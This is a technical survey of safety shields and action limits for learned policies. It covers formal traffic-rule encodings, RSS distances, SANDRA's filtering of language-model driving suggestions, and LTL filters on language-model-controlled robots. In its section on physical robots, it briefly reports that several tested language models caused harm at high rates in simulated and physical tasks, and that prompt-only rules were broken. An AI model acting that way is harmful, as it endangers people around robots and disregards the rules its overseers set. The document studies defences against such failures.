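A designer can make projection the last layer of the policy network instead of treating it as part of the environment. The training algorithm then calculates how the executed action changes with the network's output. This does not help in the example, because changing the output from 0 to 0.1 leaves the executed action at −1, so the calculated slope is exactly zero whatever the critic estimates.

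Markgraf and colleagues prove that both designs have the same best achievable return. They also prove that every training update is identical for algorithms such as A2C, which choose actions at random and estimate only the value of states. The designs differ with TD3. The experiments covered four tasks, with seven training runs per configuration and ten test seeds per run. As remedies for action aliasing, they tested a reward penalty in the environment design, and either an extra loss term or a separate critic for penalties in the policy design. The table gives mean returns with TD3, using the best of four penalty weights.

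| Task | Projection in environment | With penalty | Projection in policy | With the better remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 |

Projection in the policy was much worse on three tasks without remedies, and several training runs failed to converge. With remedies, it matched or beat the environment design but took roughly 4 to 12 times as long to compute. The last column somewhat overstates performance because it reports the best of eight variants (two remedies with four weights each), while the penalty column reports the best of four.

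A penalty can help or harm, depending on the algorithm. On the pendulum task, a penalty weight of 0.5 improved A2C's return from −177 to −25. TD3 was already doing well without a penalty, and a weight of 2 lowered its return from −11.5 to −45.5.

### How much reward the limits cost

The walker gives the most direct measure of how much action limits reduce performance. Stolz and colleagues also trained PPO without any power limit, and it did only slightly better than the ray mask, although it almost always used actions outside the allowed set. Heavily restricting single actions therefore reduced performance only slightly, presumably because the walker could find a different gait that used less power.

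In the quadrotor benchmark, the enforcement method affected performance more than the envelope did. Discrete PPO scored −0.11 both without a safeguard and with random replacement and a penalty. Inside the same envelope, it scored −0.44 when the safeguard used projection and the data contained the executed actions. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) supports this reading by proving that a safety filter need not prevent the policy from reaching the best performance possible under the safety constraint.

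These stabilisation tasks are poor tests of how much reward is lost by enforcing action limits, however, because the quadrotor earns the most at the centre of the safe region and gains nothing by leaving it. A rule that conflicts with the reward can lower the return much more, as with the short deadlines of Wen and colleagues. The learning method can also lower the return. In the building-energy task, TD3 with a penalty weight of 1 never proposed a forbidden action in the tests, but its return fell from −16.1 to −23.1.

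### Whether limits speed up learning

Action limits usually reduce the number of training steps a policy needs. In Stolz and colleagues' navigation and quadrotor tasks, masked policies started with higher rewards than ordinary PPO and learned faster. The allowed set covered on average 70% of the action range in navigation and 25% to 28% in the quadrotor tasks, so the policies wasted fewer attempts on useless actions. Krasowski and colleagues found that safeguarded policies learned about as fast as unsafeguarded ones, or faster. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) also reports that filters reduce the data needed and occasionally improve final performance.

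A method that reduces the number of training steps can still take longer to train. On the walker, the ray mask multiplies computing time per step by 2.7, so it shortens training only if the policy needs less than 37% as many steps. On a physical robot, where each step takes a fixed time and a crash is expensive, the number of steps matters more than computing time. Action limits can also slow learning through action aliasing, as happened in the failed runs with projection in the policy.

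### Running a policy without its shield

Krasowski, Stolz, Markgraf and their colleagues all tested their safeguarded policies only with the safeguard on, but the intervention rates give some indication of how the policies would behave without it. With TD3 and projection in the environment, the quadrotor policies of Markgraf and colleagues triggered the safeguard 194 times per episode. A penalty weight of 2 reduced this to 46, which is still far too many to suggest that the policy could fly safely alone.

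The crossing example shows that a high-scoring policy can depend completely on its shield. With projection and no penalty, an output of 2 gets the same reward as an output of −1, because the robot brakes at 1 m/s² either way. Without the projection, a robot that accelerates at 2 m/s² from 4.2 metres away reaches the closed crossing in 0.9 seconds.

If the safeguard never intervenes in an episode, the episode would have gone the same way without it. The building-energy policies with a penalty weight of 1 triggered no interventions in 70 test episodes, so they are the best candidates for running without the safeguard. If these episodes can be treated as independent, then with 95% confidence the policies would propose a forbidden action in at most 4.2% of episodes. Not every such proposal would lead to a violation, but this bound is much weaker than the guarantee with the safeguard on. *Safety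 Filtering While Training* mentions that some researchers phase out the filter during training, but it focuses on certified performance, for which the filter stays on.

### From forbidden regions to temporal logic

The benchmarks of Krasowski, Stolz and Markgraf and their colleagues use invariant sets, obstacles or fixed limits, not temporal-logic formulas. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* starts from temporal-logic properties. In one grid world, the shield limits the probability of ever touching lava on slippery ground, and in another, the probability that an adversary ever catches the agent. The researchers trained masked PPO at several risk thresholds and ordinary PPO, with five runs each. Both properties specify only what the agent must avoid and include no deadlines or task order.

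*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) handles richer formulas, with sequences of goals and safety rules that change between stages. The policy chooses the action with the highest estimated return among those that a second network classifies as safe. This works like a mask, but the second network learns what is safe from experience, so the mask is uncertified and can allow unsafe actions, especially early in training.

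The results on region rules partly carry over to safety formulas. Once the state includes the automaton's memory, a safety formula is also a rule about which states to avoid, and projection causes action aliasing there too. But formulas with alternatives can split the set of allowed actions. Suppose the robot can either stop before the crossing or clear it before it closes, so it must either brake or accelerate at 1 m/s² or more. Projection would turn an output of −0.1 into braking and 0.1 into acceleration, so a tiny change in the network's output could reverse the robot's behaviour. The masks of Stolz and colleagues and the analysis of Markgraf and colleagues do not cover this case because they assume convex sets.

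Krasowski and colleagues expect their results to transfer to real systems because engineers often verify a complex robot using a simple model with an added disturbance term. This is a good reason to think a safeguard can work on a larger robot, but a weaker reason to trust any ranking of the methods, since the ranking changed between learning algorithms even on a single simulated quadrotor.

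## Driving studies with formal traffic rules

Traffic laws are harder to turn into specifications than obstacles or power limits because legislators wrote them for human drivers and courts. Researchers, many of them at the Technical University of Munich, have translated parts of German traffic law into temporal logic and built programs that require a car's planned manoeuvres to satisfy the resulting formulas.

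### From the road code to a formula

Section 4(1) of the German road traffic regulation, the StVO, requires drivers to keep a distance that is generally large enough to stop even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), turned this sentence into a formula in four steps. They gathered the statute, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and lawyers' advice. They then restated the rule precisely in ordinary language, so that lawyers could check it, and defined predicates such as "in the same lane". Finally, they combined the predicates:

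G (same lane ∧ ahead ∧ ¬O≤3 (cut-in begins) → safe distance)

This is metric temporal logic, which adds time intervals to LTL's operators. O≤3 p ("once") holds if p was true at some moment in the last three seconds. So if another driver cuts in, the car has three seconds to restore the gap.

The predicate "safe distance" stands for the law's "large enough". For a car with speed v behind one with speed v₁, it requires a gap of more than

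v·t + v²/(2b) − v₁²/(2b₁)

where t is the reaction time, and b and b₁ are the hardest braking of the rear and front car. The researchers set t to 0.3 seconds, b to 10 m/s² and b₁ to 10.5 m/s². If both cars drive at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the required gap is 9 + 45 − 42.9, or 11.1 metres. If the rear car can brake at only 8 m/s², it is 22.4 metres. A change in one assumed number thus doubles the distance, although the legal text stays the same.

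Other rules also needed numerical values. The stop-sign values in the table come from *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2022), a later study of junctions by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff.

| Concept in the rule | Number in the formula |
|---|---|
| Braking abruptly | Harder than 2 m/s² |
| Passing on the right at "slightly higher speed" | Less than 20 km/h faster |
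| Impeding the flow of traffic | At least 54 km/h below the permitted or suggested speed |
| Congestion | At least three vehicles ahead in the lane at 10 km/h or less |
| Stopping at a stop sign | Standing still for 3 s, less than 1 m before the line |

The word "generally" in section 4(1) allows exceptions, such as for convoys and cars that are just starting after a wait. A contribution to the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) handles these exceptions with two versions of the rule. One reports a violation only in clear cases, such as when neither vehicle belongs to a convoy and the speed is above 10 m/s, and the other confirms compliance only in clear cases. An action envelope needs the second version because it must not accept an action whose legality is in doubt. The same contribution notes that stopping distance depends on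 road surface, tyres, weather and temperature, so any formula can only partly define "large enough".

Human drivers often break the formal rules. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues checked more than 2,500 vehicles in highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. Only 63% kept the safe distance, 78% kept to the speed limits and 37% obeyed all eight rules tested. The distance rule is lenient at equal speeds but strict when a driver closes in on a slower car. A car travelling at 35 m/s behind one at 25 m/s must keep a gap of 42 metres. A policy that learns by imitating these drivers will learn to break the distance rule.

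At two junctions in another set of recordings, about 90% of vehicles complied with the stop-sign rule. Maierhofer and colleagues consider this low because most of the vehicles never passed a stop sign and so could not break the rule. Those that did pass one often rolled slowly over the line or stopped just beyond it. The junction rules assume an unobstructed view and leave out pedestrians and cyclists.

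### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). The model starts from physics and a notion of blame instead of a national statute. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff object that its rules therefore have no legal basis.

The RSS following distance assumes that the front car brakes as hard as it can. The rear car accelerates during its response time ρ and then brakes with at least a guaranteed strength:

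d_min = v·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v + a·ρ)²/(2b) − v₁²/(2b₁)

Here a is the rear car's maximum acceleration, b is its guaranteed braking, and b₁ is the front car's maximum braking. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero. When a = 0, the formula matches the one for German motorways.

Suppose both cars drive at 25 m/s (90 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds and the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s². The braking values below are illustrative.

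| Situation | Rear car's braking (m/s²) | Front car's braking (m/s²) | Required gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 6 | 8 | 30.0 |
| Wet road | 3 | 4 | 47.3 |
| Rear car on wet road, front car on a dry stretch under a bridge | 3 | 8 | 86.4 |

The calculation is 12.5 + 0.25 + 56.3 − 39.1 on the dry road and 12.5 + 0.25 + 112.7 − 78.1 on the wet road. A car that kept only the dry-road gap on the wet road could, in the worst case, hit the car ahead at a closing speed of about 8 m/s.

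The distance rule is easy to write in STL, where d is the current gap:

G (same lane → d − d_min ≥ 0)

According to Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), Nikos Aréchiga published an encoding of the RSS distance in STL. While the cars share a lane, the robustness value is the smallest surplus in the gap, in metres. It doesn't measure how much speed error the car can tolerate. In the dry-road example, an error of 1 m/s in the rear car's speed changes the required gap by almost 5 metres, so a 4-metre surplus would not cover it.

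RSS also specifies how a car must respond when the gap becomes too short, for example because another car has cut in. During the response time it may accelerate by at most a, and afterwards it must brake by at least b until the gap is safe again. An STL formula can express this with time bounds on the acceleration. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses the safe distance to describe dangerous situations instead of permitted behaviour, in formulas about disturbances by other traffic.

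*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) accepted the mechanics of RSS but questioned whether a car can know the values it needs. Braking depends on the road surface, the slope and the condition of each vehicle, and it can change mid-manoeuvre. If the car assumes the worst values everywhere, it has to leave very large gaps, and in some situations no distance guarantees safety. In the bridge example, the required gap almost doubles when only the front car's grip improves.

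They also extended the formula to cover collisions while both cars are braking. The original formula compares only where the cars stop. Suppose a car at 30 m/s can brake at 10 m/s², and the car ahead drives at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². With no response time, the rear car stops after 45 metres and the front car after 50, so the original formula requires no gap. But the rear car is faster at first and would hit the front car unless it started at least 8.3 metres behind. The German formula excludes this case by assuming that the front car can brake harder.

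Varying the parameters with driving conditions addresses the objection about variability. The original RSS paper allows different values for wet roads, ice and snow, and leaves the choice to regulators. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operating conditions into many small domains, each with its own parameters and its own proof. A car on a dry road could then keep a distance of 30 metres instead of 86. This removes much of the unnecessary caution, but each proof holds only if the car correctly identifies its current domain. The uncertainty about friction therefore moves from the distance formula to the component that classifies the road.

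### What an empty reachable set proves

Before starting a manoeuvre, a car must determine whether the manoeuvre will comply with the traffic rules. The studies from Munich use specification-compliant reachable sets to do this. For a formula φ, the set at time step k contains every state the car can reach at that step by following a drivable trajectory that avoids all predicted obstacles and satisfies φ.

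Computing this set exactly is generally infeasible, so the programs compute an over-approximation, which contains every state in the true set. If the over-approximation is empty at some step within the planning horizon, the true set is empty too, and the manoeuvre is impossible under the predictions used. A non-empty over-approximation does not prove that a compliant trajectory exists, because all its states may lie outside the true set.

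The programs often treat the car as a point that can accelerate forwards and sideways independently. With a sideways acceleration of up to 4 m/s², this point can move 2 metres to the side in one second from rest, which a real car can't do. If the only way around an obstacle is such a move, the computed set is non-empty even though the car has no way through.

The parking example of Jiang and colleagues used sets that were, if anything, too small, so membership in a set was sufficient proof. Here the proof requires both a trajectory planner and a fail-safe trajectory. The planner must find a concrete trajectory for a realistic vehicle model and check it against the formula and the predicted obstacles. The fail-safe trajectory must end in a state that stays safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place or following traffic under a verified cruise controller.

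The fail-safe trajectory extends the guarantee beyond the planning horizon. In each planning cycle, the car adopts a new plan only if the plan includes a new fail-safe trajectory, and otherwise follows the old fail-safe trajectory. A car that starts with a fail-safe trajectory therefore always has a safe continuation, as long as the assumptions about other road users hold. The argument does not cover a car that starts too close to the vehicle ahead to have a fail-safe trajectory.

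### A language model that ranks manoeuvres

*SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025; revised 2026) uses these sets to filter a language model's suggestions. A program describes the traffic in words, and the model ranks three pairs of actions from best to worst. Each pair combines a speed action (keep, accelerate, decelerate or stop) with a lane action (stay, left or right).

SANDRA translates each pair into LTL over finite traces. "Accelerate and stay in lane", for example, becomes

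G (acceleration > 0.2 m/s²) ∧ G (in current lane)

A change to the left lane becomes F G (in left lane), which requires the car to be in that lane by the end of the horizon and stay there. The program can add the formal traffic rules to this formula. It computes the reachable sets for each pair in order and accepts the first pair whose sets remain non-empty throughout the horizon. If all three pairs fail, the car follows its fail-safe trajectory.

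In one urban scenario, a car approached traffic lights at 7.7 m/s with the instruction "drive faster". The language model GPT-4o ranked accelerating into the right lane first, keeping speed in the right lane second, and decelerating in the current lane third. The first option's reachable set became empty after 2.4 seconds because of the car ahead, and the second also failed. The third passed at first but failed once the program added the traffic rules, because the car was too close to the vehicle ahead to satisfy the safe-distance rule without braking abruptly, which another rule forbids. Since all three options had failed, the car stopped under its fail-safe plan.

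The sets also depend on how the program predicts other traffic. A most-likely prediction gives each vehicle one future path, such as continuing at constant speed. A set-based prediction covers every position the vehicle could occupy within assumed limits. Lin and colleagues allowed other vehicles to accelerate by up to 12 m/s². With no other restriction, this makes a vehicle's position uncertain by 15 metres in either direction after 1.6 seconds and by 54 metres after 3 seconds. The simulations used a horizon of 1.6 seconds for set-based predictions and 3 seconds for most-likely ones.

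In the open-loop tests, the model only had to choose an action for a recorded situation. The researchers used 800 urban scenarios from the MONA dataset, treated the other vehicles' recorded paths as predictions, and left out the formal traffic rules. At least one of GPT-4o's three suggestions passed the filter in 99.8% of cases, averaged over three driving styles. After GPT-4o and Qwen3, a smaller model that runs locally, were trained on the highD motorway recordings, each model's first suggestion passed in more than 99% of cases.

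These high rates partly reflect how uneventful the recordings are. In both datasets, drivers stayed in their lane in more than 98% of cases, so a model that always output "keep speed, stay in lane" would match more than half of the recorded choices. Across the tests, the models ranked the driver's choice first in only 1.8% of lane changes to the left and in none to the right.

GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds per decision on average and Qwen3 took 0.67 seconds, while the safety check took 0.033 seconds. Checking all 12 combinations of actions was faster than waiting for a language model. The program therefore doesn't need a language model to find a permitted manoeuvre, but the model is useful for choosing among several, for instance according to a passenger's wishes.

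In the closed-loop tests, the car's decisions changed what happened next. The researchers simulated three motorway settings with ten random starting situations each and repeated every run three times. Each run had 30 steps of 0.2 seconds. They compared SANDRA with DiLu, an earlier system in which a language model drives using remembered experience but no formal checks. The table shows the results for four lanes with dense traffic.

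| Method | Runs without a collision | Steps at a safe distance | Steps without a collision or rule violation | Distance (m) | Fail-safe actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53.3% | 12.1 | 8.0 | 94.8 | none available |
| SANDRA, most-likely prediction | 73.3% | 17.5 | 10.9 | 93.7 | 6.8% |
| The same, with traffic rules | 96.7% | 27.2 | 19.9 | 68.4 | 25.0% |
| SANDRA, set-based prediction | 100% | 21.4 | 14.1 | 88.6 | 7.4% |
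| The same, with traffic rules | 100% | 27.7 | 20.9 | 70.1 | 26.9% |

With most-likely predictions, the car could enter situations where even the fail-safe action did not prevent a collision. Set-based predictions prevented all collisions in all three settings and reduced the distance driven only slightly, but they made the car brake abruptly more often. Under most-likely predictions, adding the traffic rules roughly doubled the number of fully compliant steps but reduced the distance driven by about a quarter.

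Even the best version broke at least one rule in about nine of 30 steps. Lin and colleagues explain that most runs began with the car too close to the vehicle ahead, so the car had to spend the first steps braking.

The 100% success rate is weaker evidence than it may appear. Each set-based version completed 90 runs without a collision, but the runs lasted only six seconds each and covered only 30 combinations of setting and starting situation. Even if all 90 runs were independent, they would show only that the collision rate is below 3.3% at 95% confidence.

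The proof does not fully cover these runs either. The simulator had no emergency manoeuvres, so the researchers used its "slower" command with stronger braking in place of a computed fail-safe trajectory. The program also accepted a manoeuvre when an over-approximated set was non-empty, without finding a trajectory for a realistic car. The results still show that the filter greatly reduces collisions, and that the choice of prediction matters as much as the choice of rules. They are weaker evidence about a real car's reaction time, because the simulated car made a new decision every 0.2 seconds, far faster than either language model could answer.

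### Repairing a planned trajectory

Lin, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis*, present a program that runs between any trajectory planner and the car's controller. When it detects a future rule violation, it keeps the beginning of the trajectory and replaces the rest. A filter that can only accept or reject a manoeuvre may throw away a plan that needs just a small correction.

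The program first breaks the formula into alternatives. A car can satisfy the safe-distance rule by keeping the distance, no longer being behind the other car, or leaving its lane. The rule does not apply just after a cut-in. A logic solver picks an alternative that seems easy to achieve. The program then estimates the latest moment at which braking, accelerating or steering could still achieve it, computes reachable sets from that moment, and optimises a trajectory inside them. If this fails, the solver tries another alternative.

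In a motorway example, the planned trajectory would have broken the distance rule after 2.6 seconds and the speed limit after 3 seconds. The program kept the first 2.4 seconds and then made the car brake. The repair took 127 milliseconds, while two methods that replanned the whole trajectory took 1.4 and 1.7 seconds.

Lin and colleagues compared the methods on 150 scenarios in which recorded drivers had broken a rule.

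| Method | Distance and speed rules | Stop-line rule | Priority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 98.5% | 98.9% | 75.0% |
| Replanning by mixed-integer optimisation | 97.7% | 69.7% | 33.3% |
| Replanning from sampled trajectories | 98.4% | 67.0% | 32.4% |

The percentages are the share of scenarios in which a method found a compliant trajectory. All three methods did about equally well for distance and speed. Repair did clearly better at junctions, where the other methods either described the conflict area too coarsely or sampled too few suitable trajectories. Repair's average computing time was 114 milliseconds.

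The program checks every repaired trajectory against the rules before releasing it, because an over-approximated set can contain states that violate them. This check makes the released trajectories reliable. However, the program may miss other compliant trajectories because, when it splits a rule into alternatives, it requires the car to satisfy one alternative for the whole period. For example, it may overlook a solution in which the car first keeps its distance and later changes lanes. If the program finds no repair, the car needs its fail-safe plan, even though a compliant trajectory may still exist.

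The researchers also tested the program in the driving simulator CARLA and on a Volkswagen van whose planner ignored stop lines. The van stopped in front of the line for about five seconds, although the rule required only three, because the sensor software used so much computing power that planning and repair ran more slowly than intended. This delay was harmless at a stop line, but a late repair could be dangerous when the van has to brake for other traffic.

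### Three cars at a junction

The studies so far control one car and predict the rest. Munhoz Arfvidsson, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Ensuring Safety at Intelligent Intersections*, consider a junction where a central system coordinates every vehicle. It gives the vehicles an order of priority and assigns each one the formula

F goal ∧ G traffic rules ∧ G ¬(conflict with a higher-priority vehicle)

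The first vehicle can ignore the others. The second must avoid the first, and the third must avoid both. The program builds a temporal logic tree for each vehicle in turn and treats the regions that higher-priority vehicles may occupy as moving obstacles.

This fixed order makes the computation possible because each vehicle gets its own grid of about 2.3 million points, whereas a joint grid for all three would have about 10¹⁹. However, it may rule out some efficient solutions in which vehicles adapt to each other.

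In a simulated T-junction with three vehicles and a horizon of ten seconds, the program found a safe set for each vehicle. In advance, it computed the part that ignores other traffic, which took 13 to 16 seconds per vehicle. The update for higher-priority traffic took another 6.7 seconds for the second vehicle and 8.3 seconds for the third. Munhoz Arfvidsson and colleagues conclude that this is fast enough for vehicles still approaching the junction, but too slow for those already in it.

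The guarantee holds only if each vehicle stays inside the region reserved for it. A larger region makes other vehicles wait longer, while a smaller one increases the risk that the vehicle leaves it, and the study does not determine the right size. The example also imposes a minimum speed so that no vehicle blocks the junction, but this means a car would violate the formula if it stopped for a pedestrian. A system for public roads would therefore need an emergency rule that overrides the minimum speed, and new safe sets for the vehicles behind.

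## Physical robots, warehouses and commercial vehicles

Physical trials of action limits on robots with learned policies are still rare and small. Many of the newer trials involve robots that take instructions in ordinary language, because a language model can generate almost any action, including ones the robot's designers never considered.

### Language models that propose actions

Yang, Raman and colleagues, in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, put an LTL filter between the language model GPT-4 and Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. They worked at Brown University and presented the system at a robotics conference in May 2024. GPT-4 chose one action at a time, such as "walk to bathroom". Another program translated English rules into LTL, and experts checked the formulas. "Enter the living room before the bathroom", for example, can be written as

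¬bathroom U living room

An automaton tracked the rules. If the next action would break one, the program blocked it before the robot moved and gave GPT-4 the reason so that the model could propose another action.

The robot had two tasks in a room with 23 objects and landmarks. The researchers gradually raised the number of rules per task to ten and ran each task twice.

| Method | Safety rate | Task success rate |
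|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the rules in its prompt | 34% | 98% |
| A language model that writes a control program | 55% | 53% |
| GPT-4 with the safety chip | 100% | 98% |

The robot that had the rules only in its prompt never complied when there were more than five. In three further tests where the rules made the task impossible, the safety chip stopped the robot, while both other methods attempted the task and broke the rules.

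If the researchers tested every number of rules from one to ten, each method had 40 runs. With 40 independent runs and no violations, the violation rate could still be as high as 7.2% at 95% confidence, and these runs were variations on only two tasks. The researchers assumed that the formulas were correct and that nothing failed mechanically, and the paper gives no response times. In a household simulator, skipping the expert check lowered the safety rate from 100% to 84% in one set of tasks and to 94% in another.

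The chip's test is weaker than the deletion algorithm. It allows an action if the automaton still has a path to an accepting state, whether or not the robot can follow that path. Suppose the robot must close any fridge it opens. The automaton always contains a path on which the door closes, but a robot with a nearly empty battery may stop before closing it. An envelope computed from a model of the robot would forbid that robot from opening the fridge.

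Rodríguez and Sánchez, in *SafeTap*, do compute their shield from a game against the surroundings, but they have tested it only in simulation. Work on a physical robot is under way. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 translates a command like "trot slowly and turn left" into 17 bits that encode foot contacts, gait, one of 16 speed levels, turning, crouching and jumping. Another 20 bits describe the terrain, slope, obstacles, wind, battery and disturbances. Together they have 2³⁷, or about 137 billion, possible values. Rodríguez and Sánchez therefore extend LTL with arithmetic on groups of bits, which keeps the rules short:

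G (terrain = slippery → speed ≤ 3)

G (slope > 8 → gait ≠ gallop)

During a run, the precomputed shield only looks up its current state in a table and, if necessary, replaces the action. The tests covered four simulated quadrupeds, each with 120 runs of 20 seconds per setting.

| Source of the commands | Violations without a shield | Violations with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Human operator | 495 | 0 |
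| Language model as planner | 560 | 0 |
| The same, with explanations of past corrections | 356 | 0 |

The shield took about 0.1 milliseconds of each 20-millisecond control step. Translating a command supposedly took 3.6 milliseconds on average, which is remarkably short for a large language model. In SANDRA's driving tests, GPT-4o needed several seconds per decision. If each command took one second to translate, the robot would run 50 control steps before the next command arrived, but the shield could still check every action.

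The zeros in the last column describe the robot's commands, not whether it fell. The slippery-terrain rule limits the commanded speed, which can drop from level 12 to level 3 in a single step, but a physical robot would still be moving fast when it reached the ice. To limit its actual speed, the model would have to include braking, as it does in the example of the robot at the crossing.

Rodríguez and Sánchez also gave the robots odd commands such as "Show us how nervous you are". Without the shield, the robots had 104 instability events in 160 runs. The paper doesn't report a comparable count for the shielded robots, so it is unclear how much the shield helped them stay upright. The shield changed about 7% of the actions in these runs, and the average speed was 35% lower.

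One of the example rules requires the robot to eventually walk after a disturbance. A 20-second run cannot violate this rule unless the rule sets a deadline.

### Checking recorded runs

*ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025), also known as SAFE-SMART, is designed for a regulator who cannot look inside a policy. The regulator records many runs, computes their robustness values for a set of STL rules and tells the designer which rules the robot breaks. The designer then changes the reward and trains the policy further, but the method does not restrict the robot's actions.

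They applied this to a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that drove at constant speed and chose among five turning rates. The table shows the share of simulated runs that satisfied each rule, with time in steps and distance in metres.

| Rule | Formula | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No long, sharp turns | G (turn rate > 0.2 → F≤50 G≤5 (turn rate ≤ 0.2)) | 9% | 36% |
| Reach the goal in time | F≤800 goal | 18% | 54% |
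| Don't linger near obstacles | G (distance < 0.5 → F≤50 (distance ≥ 0.5)) | 45% | 67% |

The retrained policy still broke the turning rule in 64% of runs. Some of the improvement may be due to longer training, because the original policy was undertrained after 500 episodes and retraining added a few hundred more. Sakano and colleagues did not train a comparison policy with the old reward for the same length of time.

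They then ran both policies on a physical TurtleBot3 at half speed in an area 2.5 metres square. Both reached the goal, and the retrained policy took a smoother path. The paper doesn't state the number of physical runs, their violation rates or any response times. Its abstract reports a 27% improvement in smooth navigation on the real robot, but the only matching figures come from simulation, where compliance rose from 9% to 36%.

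All three rules have deadlines, so a shield with step counters could enforce them if the designer had a suitable model of the robot. A regulator can check recorded runs without a model and needs nothing from the manufacturer except access to the robot, but this check finds a violation only after it has happened.

Another option is to correct a robot's instructions before it uses them. The Brief's *Can robots learn skills that actually satisfy safety rules?* (2026) summarises VASO, a system that runs a model checker on skills written by a language model. When the checker finds a violation, VASO turns the counterexample into text and uses it to revise the skill's description, without changing the model's weights. VASO reached 97% formal compliance on a wheeled robot and a quadcopter, so a shield would still be useful for the other 3%.

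Such a check is limited by what the plan contains. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates language-model agents in household simulators, gives two rules for an oven as examples. A program can use the list of planned actions to check whether the robot eventually turns the oven off, but not whether paper towels stay at a safe distance while the oven is on, because the list contains no positions. For rules like the second, *SENTINEL* merges simulated trajectories into a tree and checks every branch.

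A learned model can also act as the filter. *LEASH* (Huang, 2026) tested six current models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on 92 simulated tasks and 13 tasks with physical robots. The models generally caused harm at high rates. LEASH adds a decision model that uses images of the scene to review the task, each action and each irreversible operation. It reduced harm for all six models and largely preserved their ability to complete tasks. Such a filter can recognise hazards that nobody has written down as a formula, but it can also make mistakes, and its error rate has no proven bound.

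### Ten robots on one floor

A warehouse with many robots is much harder to analyse than a single machine, because the robots' possible positions multiply. Ten robots on 1,000 cells have up to 10³⁰ joint positions, and excluding those where robots share a cell removes less than 5% of them. If every robot can wait or move in four directions, each joint position has almost ten million joint actions. The deletion algorithm cannot handle a game of this size, so engineers have to divide it into smaller games.

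One way to prevent collisions among ten robots is to have a central program assign cells to them so that no two reservations overlap. Each robot's envelope allows only moves into its own reserved cells, so the envelope depends only on that robot's position and reservations. A learned policy can choose which route to request, and retraining it doesn't affect the proof against collisions.

Throughput depends on how much space each robot reserves. Suppose an aisle is 20 cells long and too narrow for passing, and robots move one cell per second. If each robot reserves the whole aisle, three robots per minute can use it. If each reserves only three cells at a time, 20 per minute can follow one another, but two robots that enter from opposite ends will meet and block each other. Making the aisle one-way prevents this, though some robots will have to take longer routes.

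Reservations can also prevent every collision and still stop deliveries. If four robots fill a loop of four cells and each needs the cell ahead of it, all four wait forever. A rule that keeps one cell of the loop free avoids this deadlock, but it also forbids some situations that would have resolved themselves.

Another way is to give each robot a local contract, which states what it guarantees to its neighbours and what it assumes about them. Suppose two robots drive towards each other at 2 m/s and each can brake at 2 m/s², so each needs 1 metre to stop. If each contract assumes only that the other robot stays below 2 m/s and brakes in time, the robots must keep at least 2 metres apart. If one of them is standing still, an envelope for the pair would allow the other to approach to 1 metre before braking.

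For safety rules, such contracts can depend on each other. If every robot satisfies its contract in the next step whenever all robots have satisfied theirs so far, no robot can be the first to violate one. This argument fails for liveness rules, which require something to happen eventually. Suppose robot A's contract requires it to enter a corridor eventually if robot B does, and B's contract requires the same if A does. Both contracts are satisfied even if neither robot ever moves.

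Separate shields can work without communication, but conflicts then have to be settled in advance. Suppose ten robots share a crossing that takes six seconds to clear, and each has a fixed six-second slot in every minute. A robot that arrives at a random moment waits 30 seconds on average for its next slot, even when no other robot is nearby and a central shield would let it cross at once.

Little of the evidence for groups of robots comes from learned policies. Jansen and colleagues simulated a warehouse in which only one fork-lift was learning, and Munhoz Arfvidsson and colleagues did not test learned policies at their junction.

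### What driving companies publish

Among driving companies, Mobileye has published an explicit action bound, the minimum following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. It has also published proofs about cars that obey this rule, but they do not show that the software in a particular car obeys it. Aréchiga expresses the distance as a specification in signal temporal logic (STL), so an outsider with measurements of position and speed can check whether a car kept the distance for a given set of parameters.

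Waymo and Aurora have published accounts of their safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that divides a broad claim, such as "the vehicle is acceptably safe on public roads", into narrower ones and supports each with evidence from analysis, simulation or road tests. It can include a formal proof but doesn't have to. In these accounts, the companies explain how they argue for safety but do not define a set of permitted actions that an outsider could compare with a planned manoeuvre.

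Companies also publish crash statistics, which measure the combined safety of the policy, sensors, brakes, maintenance and choice of roads. They can show that a fleet crashes less often than human drivers on similar roads, but measuring the rate of rare events requires very long distances. US traffic kills slightly more than one person per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate is below one per 100 million miles. Miles driven before a major software update count towards that total only if the new version drives similarly.

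A low crash rate is also weak evidence that a car obeyed a formal rule. Many drivers in the German motorway recordings broke the safe-distance rule, yet crashes on such roads are rare. A car could likewise leave its envelope many times without crashing.

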